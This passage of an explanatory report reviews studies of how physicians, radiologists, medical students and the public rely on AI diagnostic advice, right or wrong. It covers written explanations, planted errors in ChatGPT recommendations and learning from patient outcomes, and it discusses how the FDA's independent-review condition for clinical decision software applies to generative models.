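Written explanations made the public follow the classifier more, whether it was right or wrong, but they still gave the best overall result because it was usually right. Compared with showing the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the classifier was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong, so they would improve overall accuracy with any classifier that was right more than about 58% of the time. Average accuracy across all four formats rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, still below the 83.3% that people would have scored by following every prediction. Nearly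 all of that improvement came from recognising harmless moles, while accuracy on melanomas, where a mistake could be fatal, rose by only about a point.

GPT-4V's explanations rarely included made-up symptoms, but they often relied on ambiguous ones. When the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, the explanation was that the mole's two halves didn't match. Someone without training could look at the photograph and agree. When the classifier was wrong, these explanations also made people's confidence a less reliable guide to their accuracy.

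The physicians had a much harder task. They saw only a photograph, which could show any of 34 conditions, and typed up to three diagnoses. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without advice and about 33% of the time with it. Wrong advice had no significant effect on their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the AI's errors.

However, physicians who were right only 11.5% of the time had little accuracy to lose. If a physician replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one, the score stayed the same, so the result doesn't show that physicians resisted wrong advice. They also left much of the good advice unused. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, but the physicians' lists included the correct diagnosis in only about 60%.

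Physicians' accuracy rose by 17.7 points with GPT-4V's explanation and by 25.8 points with the prediction and its confidence alone, a difference that could be due to chance. But their confidence matched their accuracy more closely with the explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). This could be useful, because a doctor who knows that a diagnosis is doubtful can order a test or refer the patient. The finding needs confirmation, since only about 38 physicians saw each format.

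In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that experts compare an explanation with what they already know, while less experienced people treat it as part of the evidence. That would account for the difference in confidence, but the experiment can't establish this because the two groups did such different tasks.

In an earlier study, doctors were more accurate before seeing the advice, so their accuracy had more room to fall. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), 50 general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing fictitious AI advice. When the advice was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and correct treatment plans by 29, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points.

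### Comparing levels of experience

Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. In one measure, they classed a person as "deferential" if they got no case right when the AI was wrong, so a student who ignored the AI but couldn't diagnose those cases also counted as deferential. The same problem affects their finding that deferential members of the public were less accurate without advice (65.8% against 72.5%). Each person saw only two images with wrong advice, and someone who is worse at the task is more likely to get both wrong with or without AI.

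*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
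|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists did about equally well, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would have seen almost no benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

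### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Doctors could learn that a system is wrong from their patients' outcomes over time, as well as by noticing an error in a single case, as a radiologist must with an image. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

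The patients' labels were unrelated to recovery in both experiments. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Highly sensitive | Less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Effective drug: rating (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
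| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: rating (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

With the effective drug, following the labels produced evidence that seemed to support them. An average physician treated about 27 of the 30 patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 17 of the 30 labelled "less sensitive". At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group would recover and 14 in the second, because ten fewer were treated in the second group. The labels therefore looked right unless the physician compared only the treated patients, 70% of whom recovered in both groups.

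With the useless drug, about 21 of the 30 patients in each group would recover whether or not the physician treated them. Physicians still rated the drug moderately effective, and about 20 points more effective for "highly sensitive" patients. They would have seen about 16 treated patients recover in that group and 8 in the other, and these recoveries may have impressed them more than those among untreated patients.

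Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier study of anonymous internet users. But the disease and drug were fictional, so the physicians couldn't use their medical knowledge. The experiments show that medical training doesn't necessarily make people better at learning from outcomes, but they didn't test whether a cardiologist would accept a wrong label for a heart patient. The researchers also note that doctors learn to follow established classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to, and that participants may have assumed this one had been validated. That could justify treating patients according to their labels at first, but it is a weaker justification for the physicians' ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

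### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary medical resources. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

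Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group, a gap of 18.3 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered accuracy on those cases by about 37 points. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

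The course didn't make physicians immune to wrong advice. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether physicians given the flawed recommendations did worse than they would have done alone.

### Do reasons help specialists?

Experts should be better than laypeople at spotting bad arguments, so explanations might help experts catch errors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 American radiologists, who had an average of nearly 14 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each,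 or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

The figures for wrong advice don't support that conclusion. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain output. The groups also received advice of different quality, because asking GPT-4 for reasoning changed some of its diagnoses. It was right in 80% of cases with reasoning and 75% with the plain output. In cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. The reasoning still had an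 advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct, so it may have helped in some other way, perhaps by persuading radiologists to accept more right diagnoses.

When the first of GPT-4's five listed diagnoses and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists chose that diagnosis 80% of the time. This was surprising because doctors routinely compare possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early, and because ChatGPT-5's comparison of all the options had seemed to help people catch errors on law-school questions. GPT-4 listed the diagnoses in order of likelihood, which may have encouraged radiologists to choose the first.

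Jabbour and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2023 that image explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, found that 24 of the 33 studies that measured clinicians' trust reported a positive effect. Only six measured safety, of which two found a benefit, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

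### What a doctor's check adds when the system is usually better

Doctors can also do harm by rejecting good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, those with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may have rejected the model's correct answers or may not have asked it the right questions.

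A doctor's check would add less if the system were more accurate than the doctor by a wider margin. For example, a hypothetical system might be right on 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for a physician working alone. On more typical emergency cases, the system might be right on 80% and the physician on 47%.

Suppose the physician checks the system's diagnosis by working out their own, and their mistakes are unrelated to the system's. In 100 of the very hard cases, the system is wrong in 17, and the physician would have the right answer in about six of those:

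0.36 × 17 ≈ 6

To improve on the system, the physician would have to recognise the six errors they could correct and override fewer than six (about 7%) of the 83 right diagnoses. On the emergency cases, the physician could correct about 9 of the 20 errors, and would have to override fewer than 9 of the 80 right diagnoses. These estimates probably overstate how many errors the physician could correct, because cases that are hard for the system may also be hard for the physician.

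The number of right answers doesn't show how serious the mistakes are. If following a wrong diagnosis does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, rejecting six wrong diagnoses would justify rejecting up to 18 right ones. A physician in a clinic can also learn information missing from the system, such as that the patient has stopped taking a drug still listed in the record. Checking the facts behind a diagnosis could therefore be more useful than repeating the whole diagnosis.

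Help from AI can remove many errors while adding some new ones. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, physicians classified fatty deposits in neck arteries from written reports. With help from DeepSeek-R1, junior physicians made their most common error 21 times instead of 88. But 33 of their 800 readings were right without the model and wrong with it. These were mainly readings where a second opinion would be most useful, because the report was ambiguous or the deposit fell between two categories.

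### Patients who consult a chatbot

Patients usually have less knowledge than professionals to check an answer against. *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026) describes a *JAMA Dermatology* study in which people who used an AI tool correctly named the skin condition in a photograph 22.8% of the time, compared with 7.9% for people who used standard methods such as web searches. The tool did not improve users' understanding of what care to seek. When dermatologists supplied the tool's answers instead of the AI, people were still right only 36.2% of the time, so better advice alone may not be enough.

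Using a chatbot is also difficult because patients have to decide which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to believe. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave people written medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do. On their own, the language models identified conditions well, but people who used them did no better than people who used other sources.

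Patients may also struggle to choose a good chatbot. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to medical questions. The physicians clearly distinguished better models from worse ones, while the laypeople rated them all favourably. For ChatGPT, laypeople tended to find answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. These findings are only suggestive because there were so few raters, but the study directly compares how experts and laypeople judged the same answers.

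### The FDA's independent-review test

American law relies on a professional's ability to check software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software that supports medical decisions. A 2016 law excludes software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets. The software must not analyse medical images or certain other signals from tests and sensors. It must work with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines, and must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. Finally, its purpose must be to let that professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software that fails any of these conditions counts as a device, though it can still be sold.

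*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), an FDA presentation from March, gives the agency's recommendations for the review condition. The developer should describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical validation studies. The output should include the relevant facts about the patient and what is unknown. The most important information should come first, to avoid overloading the reader.

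A rationale written by the model could provide some of the information a doctor needs to judge a recommendation. Suppose a system recommends an antibiotic because the patient is allergic to penicillin and a guideline prefers this drug for such patients. The doctor can check the allergy in the record and read the guideline. But the rationale can't establish the model's accuracy, so the developer would still have to supply validation results.

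Whether the rationale counts as the "basis" for the recommendation depends on what "basis" means. If it means whatever caused the model to choose the antibiotic, a generated rationale may not qualify, because it can misstate that cause without the doctor being able to tell. If it means the evidence that supports the choice, an accurate rationale with real sources could qualify even if the model reached its answer another way. The second meaning better fits the FDA's emphasis on sources, data and patient facts. It is also more useful for catching errors if explanations help mainly by making answers easier to verify.

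The other conditions exclude many generative systems, even those that give good explanations. Tools that analyse photographs of skin, mammograms or other scans are still devices, and a chatbot for patients doesn't qualify because its user isn't a health professional. A system whose sources nobody can verify may fail the condition about medical information, and this could affect models that answer from their general training.

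The FDA also considers how much time the doctor has. Faruq and Deoras explain that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent, so software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours fails the review condition. Software that recommends a single option rather than a list doesn't strictly qualify either, but since January 2026 the FDA has said it does not intend to enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A doctor who sees one recommendation has no listed alternatives to compare it with, although seeing five diagnoses didn't help the radiologists.

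The review condition concerns the software's purpose, and its wording doesn't require developers to show that doctors catch errors in practice. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had an average of more than 12 minutes per case, access to other medical resources and training in how to evaluate AI. They had a reasonable opportunity to review ChatGPT's recommendations independently, but the planted errors still made their diagnoses worse.
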